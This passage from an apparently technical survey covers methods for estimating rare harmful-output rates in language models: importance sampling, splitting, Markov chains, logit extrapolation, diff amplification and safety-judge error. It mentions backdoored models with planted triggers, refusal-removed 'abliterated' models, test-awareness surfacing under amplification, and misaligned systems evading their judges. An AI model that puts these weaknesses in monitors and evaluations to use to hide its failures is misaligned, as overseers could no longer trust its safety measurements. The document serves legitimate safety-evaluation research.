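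Still, a typical run is more informative than plain sampling would be. With 14,336 outputs from plain sampling at this failure rate, about 84% of runs would contain no failure and return zero. The best Weighted Ensemble setting reportedly returns zero in 2.9% of runs.

The second set of tests put StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,024 samples per run, five runs and a reference of 10,000 plain outputs. These are the results for Llama on three categories of request:

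| Category | Reference | Weighted Ensemble (activations then score) | Steered proposal | Spread of 1,024 plain outputs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52 | 1.79% ± 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76 | 2.13% ± 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07 | 0.57% ± 0.13 | 0.16 |

Weighted Ensemble came closest to the reference each time. But the failures in the first two rows are so common that plain sampling would have done about as well or better. Illegal goods is the only row where the reported spread is clearly smaller than plain sampling's would be, and five runs are too few to measure a spread reliably. The steered proposal doesn't seem to have worked as intended, since only 2.3% of its disinformation outputs were harmful, a smaller share than the target model produces without steering. In Angell and colleagues'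 own tests, steering found far more failures than plain sampling did.

### Widening the definition of harm afterwards

A developer may revise a safety policy after sampling is finished. The outputs from Weighted Ensemble are still weighted samples of everything the target model might write, so the tester can apply a new judge to the stored outputs and add up the weights of those it labels harmful. The new estimate is also unbiased.

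Reusing a proposal model's outputs usually gives too low an estimate, because a proposal made for the old definition rarely produces the newly counted failures.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the story model with a prompt about a rhinoceros. They set up every method for a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold and reused the samples. At the original threshold the reference was 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, and both proposal-based methods gave estimates within 8% of it. At a threshold of 3 the reference rose to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The steered proposal gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, both less than half the reference. Weighted Ensemble with activation groups gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴. The reference at this threshold is more reliable than the one for the cabinet prompt because it comes from about 300 failures.

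The change of definition was small, however. The judge stayed the same and the new failures were milder versions of the old ones, so the old groups, which separated toxic from harmless prefixes, were still useful. If the new policy covered an unrelated kind of harm, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the old groups might be no better than random ones.

### Steering and splitting together

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines a proposal with splitting. Its central part is a twist function, written here as g, which gives every prefix a number meant to rise with ψ, its chance of ending in harm. The method uses the twist to make promising next tokens more likely, as a proposal would. Each new token multiplies the weight of its prefix by

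$$\frac{P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{Q(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}\times\frac{g(y_{\le t})}{g(y_{<t})}$$

and from time to time the method copies the heavy prefixes and drops light ones. A perfect twist would equal ψ. The proposal could then raise each token's probability by exactly g(y≤t)/g(y<t), so every factor would be 1 and the method would draw failures in the target's own proportions, like the ideal proposal Q*. Unlike plain splitting, it can get past a single unlikely word, because it changes the probability of that word.

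With an imperfect twist the weights vary, but regular copying keeps this variation from compounding over the whole output. Copying can also reduce diversity, since after enough rounds most of the surviving outputs may descend from a few early prefixes. Yang and colleagues point out that Zhao and colleagues' method for training the twist needs examples of the failure when the target is a yes-or-no event.

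Yang and colleagues tried splitting without a learned twist. For each prefix, they sampled 20 two-token continuations, measured how likely the target word was along the way, and copied the prefixes with the best averages. They did not change the model's token probabilities. Over ten single-word events with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, the method's average efficiency was 0.87 times that of plain sampling. The copies were concentrated on a few high-scoring prefixes. This is evidence against splitting on a crude score, but it does not show how well a learned twist would do on the same events.

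### Rewriting whole outputs with a Markov chain

Dorman and Gillman start from a finished output and keep revising it. Their method comes from the study of rare events in chemistry and physics, where its name is transition path sampling. It needs a numerical score φ(y) for every output, such as a toxicity score, and a bias b that sets how strongly the chain prefers high scores. At each step it picks a random position in the current output, keeps the text before it, and lets the target model write the rest again. It accepts the new version with probability

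$$\min\!\big(1,\;e^{\,b\,(\varphi_{\text{new}}-\varphi_{\text{old}})}\big)$$

and otherwise keeps the old one. A rise in score always passes. At b = 1, a fall of two points passes 13.5% of the time. Because the model itself writes the replacement text, its token probabilities cancel out of the rule, so the tester needs only the outputs and a way to continue partial ones.

If the chain runs for long enough, it visits each output in proportion to P(y|x)·e^{bφ(y)}. This distribution favours high scores by a known factor, up to an unknown constant for each bias. The researchers work out how these constants compare by running chains at several biases, close enough together that neighbouring chains often visit outputs with the same scores. An established estimator from chemistry combines all the chains into one distribution of scores under the original model, and the tail of that distribution gives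 the probability of a score above a threshold.

The tests used an even smaller story model, TinyStories-8M, with 100-token outputs from one prompt. One score was a readability index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the reading age a text requires. A model trained on children's stories should rarely write anything hard to read, so high values stood in for the unwanted behaviour. The other score was the log-probability of the output. Plain sampling generated 4.2 million outputs, and the chains generated about the same total number of tokens.

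The chains reached scores with densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could detect, and gave much narrower relative confidence intervals in the tails. Unexpectedly, many of the least readable texts they found consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model gave such texts a fairly high probability. But some tail estimates were unstable. Doubling the length of the chains changed a few by nearly 100%, from which Dorman and Gillman infer that the estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. Strongly biased chains often got stuck on one repetitive text, because almost any revision lowered the score and the rule rejected the revision.

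Two features of the method matter for refusals. First, the score has to change gradually. If the score is a judge's yes-or-no verdict, it can't guide the chain until the chain reaches a failure by chance, so Dorman and Gillman suggest a stand-in such as a count of suspicious words. Second, the chain rarely revises the beginning of an output, because a random position is seldom near the start and a revision there discards the text that produced the high score. In the algorithm as printed, the first token never changes. This is harmless for a story whose prompt breaks off in the middle of the word "rhinoceros", but if a model nearly always opens with a refusing word, most chains would begin with that word and keep it to the end. Letting the chain rewrite the whole output would allow the first word to change, though it would still do so only rarely.

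Yang and colleagues ran the method on their single-word events, where they knew the true probabilities. They used ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, with the average log-probability of the target word as the score. Each estimate took 128,000 outputs.

| True probability | Estimate from the chains | Share of sampled outputs with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
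| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

When the word's probability was below about 10⁻⁵, the chains never produced it. The standard convergence check compares parallel chains with each other, so it can pass even when all of them have missed the event. The last column suggests why they missed it. Even where the chains succeeded, the word appeared only about two to six times as often as in plain sampling. The score led them towards prefixes after which the word was more likely, but the target model still had to sample the word.

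The comparison puts the method at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues used one schedule of biases for all five events and tuned it for none of them, whereas Dorman and Gillman advise experimenting case by case. A better schedule might have reached somewhat rarer words, but it would not have changed the last draw. An event that depends on one improbable token is about the worst case for any method that samples only from the target model.

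## Extrapolating from models that fail more often

Splitting and Markov chains sample only from the target model, so a single improbable word can stop them. Angell and colleagues get past such a word by sampling from a less safe model and correcting each output with an importance weight, but the estimate usually misses failures that the less safe model rarely produces. A tester can avoid the weights by building a series of models between the less safe one and the target, counting failures in the models where they are common, and extrapolating the trend to the target. The prompt stays fixed, unlike in forecasts that extrapolate over the number of prompts.

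Reichherzer and colleagues credit this approach to Pernice and Aranguri (2026), who call it Logit Path Extrapolation.

### Blending two models

Let P be the target model, Q the less safe variant and α the target's share, between 0 and 1. At every token, the tester runs both models on the same text and takes a weighted average of their logits:

$$\text{logits}_\alpha=\alpha\,\text{logits}_P+(1-\alpha)\,\text{logits}_Q$$

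The tester draws the next token from this blend, adds it to the text and repeats. The blend is the target at α = 1 and the variant at α = 0.

Averaging logits is very different from averaging probabilities, which is how Angell and colleagues mix their two models. Suppose the model makes a single choice between refusing and complying. The odds of complying are one to a million under the target and ten to one under the variant. At equal shares, averaging the probabilities gives a 45% chance of complying, while averaging the logits gives 0.3%. The logarithm of the odds moves in a straight line between the two models:

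| Target's share α | Odds of complying | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 0.079 | 7.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

When failures are rare, the odds and the failure rate are nearly equal, so the logarithm of the rate is nearly a straight line too. A line through the log rates at α = 0.3 and 0.4 predicts a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ at α = 1, close to the true 10⁻⁶. A line through the log rates at α = 0 and 0.2 predicts 2.7 × 10⁻³, which is 2,700 times too high, because the rate can't exceed 100% and the curve flattens near that limit.

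Pernice and Aranguri therefore fit the line only where fewer than half of the outputs fail. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 outputs at each blend. Stop when at least half of them comply.
2. Go back towards the target from there, drawing a larger batch at each blend (13 to 100 outputs in their tests). Stop at the first blend where no output complies.
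3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the measured rates.
4. Read off the line's value at α = 1.

Extrapolation magnifies the noise in the measured failure rates. In the example above, 1,000 outputs at each of the two blends would give about 74 and 16 failures. Each rate is accurate to within about 25%, but the standard error of the extrapolated value is about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six to seven. Drawing more outputs at each blend reduces this error, but moving both blends closer to the target can increase it because failures become rarer. With blends of 0.4 and 0.5, about 16 and 3 outputs would fail, and the standard error would double to about 1.6 orders of magnitude.

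The stopping rule in the second step also pushes estimates upwards. A blend with a true failure rate of 0.3% produces a failure in only 26% of batches of 100 outputs, and the measured rate in those batches is at least 1%. These points enter the fit too high and flatten the line.

### A test of ranking

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with the 200 standard prompts of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The less safe variant was an "abliterated" copy of the same model, with the internal direction associated with refusing removed. GPT-5.4-mini judged the outputs using StrongREJECT's rubric. As a reference, they drew 100,000 outputs per prompt from the target at temperature 1.

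They kept only the prompts where the target never complied in 100 outputs, and divided these by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 outputs. They scored how well each method separated the two groups using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with a compliance gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen prompt without one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

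Logit Path Extrapolation matched plain sampling's score with up to 30 times fewer outputs. It also beat an importance-sampling baseline that used the abliterated model as the proposal.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would not change if every estimate were a thousand times too high. The factor of 30 therefore measures how efficiently the method finds prompts that can fail. It does not measure whether a prompt with an estimate of 10⁻⁵ actually fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³. Prompts that rarely fail can also be put in the wrong group, since a prompt with r = 10⁻⁵ has a 37% chance of showing no failure in 100,000 outputs.

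The score for plain sampling depends only on whether a failure appears. Pernice and Aranguri simulated plain sampling by drawing failures at the rate in the reference run, so prompts in the second group always got an estimate of zero. A prompt in the first group ranks above all of them if it shows a failure and ties with them if it doesn't. With 1,000 outputs and r = 10⁻⁴, a failure appears in about 10% of simulated runs, which gives a score of 0.55. A method that can rank prompts without seeing the target model fail could score much higher.

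The importance-sampling baseline was weaker than the method Angell and colleagues recommend. It drew whole outputs from the abliterated model instead of switching to the target model after a few tokens, so every token added a factor to the importance weight. It also used no mixing or tuning.

### The slope of the log failure rate

In the example, the line was straight because the model made one choice and could fail in one way. A real output involves many choices, and Reichherzer and colleagues prove a formula for the slope that covers this case.

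Write Q_α for the blended model and r_α for its failure rate on the prompt. For a token v after the text h, which includes the prompt, let δ be the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, target over variant:

$$\delta(v\mid h)=\ln\frac{P(v\mid h)}{Q(v\mid h)}$$

Blending the logits gives

$$\ln Q_\alpha(v\mid h)=\ln Q(v\mid h)+\alpha\,\delta(v\mid h)-\ln Z_\alpha(h)$$

where Z_α(h) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As α rises, the first term stays fixed and the second grows at the rate δ(v|h). The derivative of ln Z_α(h) is the average of δ over the blend's own next-token distribution. The log-probability of one token therefore changes at the rate of its own δ minus the average δ at that step. Adding up the tokens of an output gives what statisticians call its score:

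$$G_\alpha(y)=\sum_{t}\Big(\delta(y_t\mid h_t)-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q_\alpha(\cdot\mid h_t)}\big[\delta(v\mid h_t)\big]\Big)$$

The failure rate r_α is the sum of Q_α(y|x) over all harmful outputs. The derivative of each term is the term itself times G_α(y), and dividing by r_α turns the sum into an average over failures:

$$\frac{d\ln r_\alpha}{d\alpha}=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}\frac{Q_\alpha(y\mid x)}{r_\alpha}\,G_\alpha(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[G_\alpha(y)\mid y\ \text{harmful}\big]$$

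So the slope at a given blend is the mean score of the failures that blend produces. The line is straight if this mean is the same at every blend between the measured ones and the target, but the definition doesn't guarantee that.

Differentiating once more gives the curvature:

$$\frac{d^2\ln r_\alpha}{d\alpha^2}=\operatorname{Var}\big(G_\alpha\mid\text{harmful}\big)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\operatorname{Var}_{v\sim Q_\alpha(\cdot\mid h_t)}\big(\delta(v\mid h_t)\big)\,\Big|\,\text{harmful}\Big]$$

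The two terms bend the curve in opposite directions. The second bends it down towards the target, so a straight line overestimates r. It is the only term in the refuse-or-comply example, and it matters only where complying is common.

The first term is large when different failures have very different scores, and it makes a straight line underestimate r. For example, the lopsided proposal from the section on importance sampling almost never wrote the hedged answers that make up nine in ten of the target's failures. If we treat blunt, hedged and refusing answers as one three-way choice and blend the proposal with the target, the blunt rate falls steeply towards 0.00001 along the path. The hedged rate overtakes it only beyond α = 0.86, where the total failure rate is about one in 10,000 and small batches contain no failures. A line fitted where failures are common therefore gives an estimate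 of about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value.

A confidence bound would need a limit on the curvature along the whole path, including the part where the tester sees no failures. Reichherzer and colleagues show that if the curvature never exceeds C in size, it adds at most CΔ²/2 to the error in ln r, where Δ is the distance extrapolated. But C is unknown, and measuring the curvature at one blend does not limit it at others. The usual margin of error for a line fit covers only the noise in the measured rates.

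### Amplifying a difference to find rare behaviour

The same arithmetic can carry a model beyond either end of the path. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Aranguri and McGrath, uses it to look for behaviour that a training run has introduced by accident. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The method takes the logits of the model before and after the training run and exaggerates the change by a strength γ:

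$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}}=\text{logits}_{\text{after}}+\gamma\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}}-\text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

This technique, logit difference amplification, made rare behaviour much more common in three tests:

| Model and behaviour | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | Strength γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad: harmful answers to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
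| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning: complying with one harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A model with a planted trigger: the hidden phrase appearing without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The OLMo result gave an early warning, since the fully trained model complied with the request in 1 of 100 outputs. But the amplified rate does not estimate how often the model complies. It was more than 600 times the true rate at 5% of training, which was below 6 × 10⁻⁵ by the rule of three, and four times the rate of the fully trained model. Goodfire states that the tool helps to detect behaviours but would overestimate how often they occur.

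The OLMo and Llama tests also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which can exclude an unlikely compliant opening. The true rate at that setting may have been exactly zero, and amplification may have made the opening likely enough to be sampled again.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports using the method before release to compare the model with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Amplification made the model more likely to remark that a scenario looked like a test, and often made it do so earlier. It also revealed a tendency to be blunt, which Anthropic attributes to training the model against flattery.

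Amplifying too strongly produces incoherent text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that if the model ranks the relevant tokens very low, the strength needed to bring them up may already make the text incoherent. They instead read the logit differences directly on ordinary web text, without sampling. This shows what a training run changed, but it produces no outputs for a judge to check for harm.

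*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) uses one model instead of two. It runs the model once normally and once with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then adds a multiple of the second set of log-probabilities to the first. On Qwen3.5-4B, the average score for encouraging self-harm, on a scale from 0 to 100%, was 99.5% with this method and 51% for the best of several ordinary samples. Skapars and Manino argue that concrete examples are more useful to developers than a probability, because developers can inspect an example, trace its cause and reuse it in training. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release also needs to know how common such examples are.

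### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues use amplification to estimate how often a fine-tuned model, one given extra training on a narrow task, fails. Their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), applies amplification in reverse. If safety training made a failure rarer, undoing the change it made to the logits makes the failure more common, and moving the logits further in the same direction makes it more common still.

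Reichherzer and colleagues number positions on the path so that the fine-tuned model is at −1, the base model before fine-tuning is at 0, and positive positions go beyond the base. In their introductory example, the task is to compare two secret tokens, and they had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to avoid a plain equality test because its running time can leak information. Two thousand outputs from either model typically contain no failures. A straight line through four positions between 3.0 and 4.5, with 4,096 outputs in all, gave rates within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both models. The direct counts took about 87 times as many outputs. They acknowledge that part of this agreement was luck, and ALE replaces the hand-picked positions with a procedure.

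The first step is to find a position where failures are common but the rate has not started to level off, preferably without using a judge. ALE draws 128 outputs at each position and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the amplified model and the base, which needs only token probabilities. Raising a failure rate from r to 1 requires a divergence of at least ln(1/r). If amplification changed only how often the model fails, the divergence would level off at exactly that value, so a plateau at 11.5 would mean a base rate of 10⁻⁵. But amplification also changes which failures and which harmless outputs the model writes, which adds to the divergence and makes the implied rate too low. ALE therefore uses the divergences only to choose a position. It converts them into rough rates, looks for a stretch where the logarithm of the rate rises steadily, and takes the end of that stretch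 nearest to where the rate levels off.

The tester then draws 1,024 new outputs at the chosen position and sends them to the judge. In the running example, the position was 4.5 and 124 outputs failed. The fraction that fail is the failure rate there, and the formula above gives the slope from the failures' average score. One batch is therefore enough to draw the line, and the scores use only probabilities the models have already computed. ALE also computes an importance-sampling estimate from the same outputs as a cross-check. ALE abstains if more than half of the batch fails, fewer than two outputs fail, or the slope has the wrong sign.

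### How accurate the extrapolation was

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's extrapolated failure rates with direct counts for 41 targets, each a particular model on a particular prompt, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Unlike the HarmBench test, this one checked the size of the estimated rates. Twenty-nine targets were short code expressions and twelve were whole functions from CWEval, a benchmark of secure programming. The extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41. Most targets at these rates would show no failures if one directly drew only as many outputs as ALE uses.

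The slope formula seems to help. On 32 short-expression targets, ALE with 1,024 outputs at one position was typically off by a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four positions with 256 outputs each.

They also compared ALE with importance sampling along the same path, using Angell and colleagues' cross-entropy method to choose the proposal. On short expressions, importance sampling was more accurate, with a typical error of 1.19 against ALE's 1.36, but it needed 56,100 judged outputs to ALE's 14,300. ALE generated 50,200 outputs in total, including those from its scan, so it mainly reduced the amount of judging.

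On whole functions, the two estimators can differ by orders of magnitude. The base model failed too often on these tasks, so Reichherzer and colleagues replaced the base and fine-tuned models with an earlier and a later checkpoint (saved stage) of the same fine-tuning run. This table shows four of the targets, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means a perfect match. The last column gives the share of the target's failing programs that the amplified models also produced.

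| Task and model | Direct rate | ALE's line | Importance sampling, same batch | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later checkpoint | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Reading data files, later checkpoint | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Handling search patterns, later checkpoint | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |
| Encryption, earlier checkpoint | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |

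In these four rows, importance sampling came close to the direct count only where the covered share was high. Extrapolating along the line avoids the largest errors because it only requires the total failure rate to follow the trend. In the first row, the extrapolated estimate was within about 30% of the direct count, even though none of the target's failing programs appeared in the amplified samples.

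The data-file task shows that such agreement can be unreliable. Reichherzer and colleagues wanted to measure how often the code loaded untrusted data with an unsafe function. But in the direct counts for the two later checkpoints, every failure came from code that used the safe function but failed to catch an error, which the benchmark's test rejected. The line came within 14% of the direct count for one checkpoint and was eight times too low for the other. There is no reason to expect a slope measured on one kind of failure to predict the rate of another, so the close result looks like a coincidence.

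Extrapolated estimates depend heavily on the choice of position. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved the measurement one unit closer to saturation, only 6 of 35 extrapolated estimates stayed within a factor of three. All 35 importance sampling estimates were still within a factor of three after a move of two units. On one task, ALE chose a position where 698 of 1,024 outputs failed, and the line would have overestimated the two models' rates by factors of 10.8 and 71. ALE now abstains when more than half of the batch fails, which excludes this case. Reichherzer and colleagues added that rule after they had the direct counts, so it has not yet been tested on new data.

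A separate run on new scans used only the strictest rule for choosing a position. It gave an estimate within a factor of three for 30 of 35 short-expression targets and none for the other five. This is good evidence that the short-expression results don't depend on lucky positions.

The experiments used only one model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts. Short expressions had a limit of 48 tokens, and the functions had a median length of at most 56. Each of the 41 targets had at least five failures in its direct count, so ALE is untested at rates of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹, where the line would have to extend much further past the last observed failure. ALE also requires the full next-token probabilities of two versions of the model and a fine-tuning change that affects the failure in question, so an outside tester who can see only a commercial model's answers can't use it.

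## Checking an estimate too small to confirm by sampling

Reichherzer and colleagues could check their extrapolated rates because each of their 41 targets failed at least five times in a direct count. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, observing five failures would take about five billion outputs, so a tester needs another way to check an estimate. The estimate can be wrong because the sampling method missed something or because the judge mislabelled outputs. Judge mistakes affect every method, and drawing more outputs doesn't correct them.

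### Judge mistakes at small probabilities

Up to now r(x) has been the rate at which the judge flags outputs. To discuss the judge's mistakes we need a separate symbol, m, for that rate. In this section r means the rate at which outputs are really harmful, as a careful human reader would label them. Let a be the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags, and b the share of harmful outputs that it misses. Then

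$$m=(1-b)\,r+a\,(1-r)$$

When the judge misses harmful outputs, the measured rate m falls to a constant fraction of the true rate r. A judge that misses 40% of them makes m too low by a factor of 1.7, which matters little when the question is whether r is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁷. False flags add about the same amount to m however small r is. If r = 10⁻⁶ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, m is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the true rate.

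In 10,000 plain outputs to such a prompt, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%, and the chance of a real failure is 1%, so a single flag is weak evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a rule for measuring the strength of this evidence. If a testing procedure would report a failure with probability ε even for a model that cannot fail, a reported failure multiplies the odds that the model can fail by 1/ε. Here ε is 0.63, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.6. If a person reads every flagged output and wrongly confirms one false flag in a hundred, ε falls to about 1% and the factor rises to about 100.

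The same arithmetic applies to Angell and colleagues' count of requests that ever produce a harmful output. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of their models, the judge flagged at least one of 10,000 outputs for 17.9% of requests. If the judge's false-flag rate on Olmo's outputs was the same for every request, it was at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵, because a higher rate would have put flags on more requests. False flags alone could explain Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% only if the rate were nearly seven times as high. So most of Llama's count is probably real, unless the judge mistakes its refusals for compliance much more often than Olmo's.

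False flags affect importance sampling differently. Under the balanced proposal described earlier, a wrongly flagged refusal has a weight of about 2, so one among 500 outputs adds 0.004 to the estimate. But most runs contain no false flags and estimate r, while a long plain sample estimates m. At r = 10⁻⁶, the importance sampling estimate would be a hundred times smaller than the plain one, and a tester who trusted the plain sample would wrongly blame importance sampling for the difference.

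### How often safety judges are wrong

Several recent papers compare a judge's labels with those of human readers. *SARSteer* (2025), on models that take audio input, checked 500 labels, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked 270. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) checked 375. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked 855 pairs of answers from AI agents, with one answer in each pair written with access to stored memories and one without. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had people label 2,869 responses from models that read images, about half of them to harmless prompts.

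| Responses judged | Harmless ones flagged (a) | Harmful ones missed (b) |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 10 of 75 (13%) | about 26 of 195 (13%) |
| *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* | 12 of 135 (8.9%) | 19 of 240 (7.9%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 4 of 83 (4.8%) |
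| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |
| *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, harmless prompts | 23.4% | 42.2% |

For the second row, the paper gives 3.7% and 9.6%, which are shares of all 270 responses. The table corrects this by dividing by the numbers of harmless and harmful responses separately. Those two numbers are calculated from the paper's other figures.

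In the last row, only 3.1% of the responses were really harmful. By the formula above, the judge would flag about 24% of them, and more than nine in ten of those flags would be false.

These rates don't carry over from one setting to another. The judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* flagged harmless answers almost four times as often when the agent had used its memory. Judges also differ in which mistake they make more often. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that three judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, in one case by about fourteen to one. Adding worked examples to that judge's instructions reduced the ratio to about five to one. A safety filter also kept one judge from labelling some answers. A disproportionate share of these were bad, so leaving them out of the count would lower the measured rate of harmful outputs.

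In all 43 false flags in *SARSteer*, the model refused, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested something legitimate, and the judge flagged the response because of its topic. A well-trained model often writes such refusals, and they have large importance weights.

Human readers also disagree on some labels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.75 between human readers in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* and 0.69 in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. *IndicSafe* (2026) measured a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human readers on 3,000 responses, and attributed many of the differences to borderline cases. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at recognising explicit harm such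 as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The choice of judge therefore affects the estimate of r more for a prompt about investments than for one about weapons.

### Correcting for the judge

If a tester knows a and b, solving the formula for r removes their effect:

$$r=\frac{m-a}{1-a-b}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the split-image judge's false-flag rate of 8.9% and miss rate of 7.9%, a flagged share of 20% corrects to 13.4%. But the false-flag rate is estimated from 12 mistakes in 135 responses, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Over that range, the corrected value falls from about 17% to 6%.

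The correction is useless for rare failures. With r = 10⁻⁶ and a = 10⁻⁴ as before, measuring r to within 10% would take about ten billion plain outputs even if the tester knew a exactly. That is a hundred times as many as with a perfect judge, because false flags outnumber real failures a hundred to one and their number varies randomly. The tester would also have to know a to within one part in a thousand, and none of the human checks in the table is nearly that precise. By the rule of three, a judge that made no mistakes on 772 harmless responses could still have a false-flag rate of 0.4%.

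Having a person read the flagged outputs works much better. A million plain outputs from this prompt would contain about 101 flags, of which one on average would be real, and a person can read 101 outputs in an afternoon. This removes the false flags, whatever the value of a. If there are too many flags to read, a random sample is enough, because m times the share of flags that are real equals (1 − b)r. The reader should judge each output by its text alone. A real failure with a very large importance weight has to stay in the estimate, even if it looks like an outlier. A second model can do some of the reading, but it may well wrongly flag the same refusals as the first.

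Rechecking flagged outputs can't find the harmful outputs that the judge missed, because those weren't flagged. Suppose r = 10⁻⁴ and the judge misses 8% of harmful outputs. A plain sample with 250 failures has about 20 misses among 2.5 million outputs. A proposal that fails half the time produces 250 failures in 500 outputs, which leaves the 20 misses among 270 unflagged outputs, few enough to read. Importance sampling therefore reduces the work of checking the judge as well as of counting failures. It won't help with a kind of failure that the proposal rarely produces. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that its judge can't detect.

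### Where a reference value comes from

To test an estimator, researchers need events whose probability they already know, most directly from a very large plain sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts through models with one to four layers, and Parulekar and Liu reuse that sample. Its size was practical because each prompt needs only one next-token prediction and no judge, since the event is that the model ranks a particular token as most likely.

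Even in that sample, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ has only about four expected hits, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. The error is 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. Parulekar and Liu drew their test events from those whose measured probability lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so an event near the lower limit could be included because it happened to get more hits than expected. Reference values near that limit will therefore tend to be too high, which makes accurate estimates look too low. When they kept only events with at least 20 or 50 hits, their own method no longer beat the main alternative at every model size under a score that treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

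Nobody has drawn samples of this size for the judged failures of a full-sized model. Such a sample would determine m but not r.

Yang and colleagues got more precise references from next-token probabilities, as described earlier. Their estimate for the rarest single-token event they used on Gemma-2, with probability 1.08 × 10⁻⁹, had a relative standard error of 1.3%. For events that require three words, they added the probability of the last missing word at each position where the other two had already appeared. Most outputs never reached such a position and contributed nothing, and the error rose to 7% for an event of probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. Counting that event in the same 512,000 outputs would have given an error of about 125%. They could not use next-token probabilities for the profanity classifier, so they counted outputs instead, with an error of 15% for an event of probability 8.6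 × 10⁻⁵.

These references thus become less precise as the event gets closer to a judgment of a whole text. Passing the check on single tokens shows that a method's weights behave well at probabilities around 10⁻⁹, but not that the method would work on harmful answers.

A tester with no reference value can run two unrelated methods and see whether they agree, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the trained proposal estimated a token's probability at 7.48 × 10⁻⁶ and the Markov chain method of Dorman and Gillman gave 7.40 × 10⁻⁶. These estimates differ by only about 1%, but both are about a third below the true value of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. The chains had produced the token only eight or nine times, so part of the agreement was luck.

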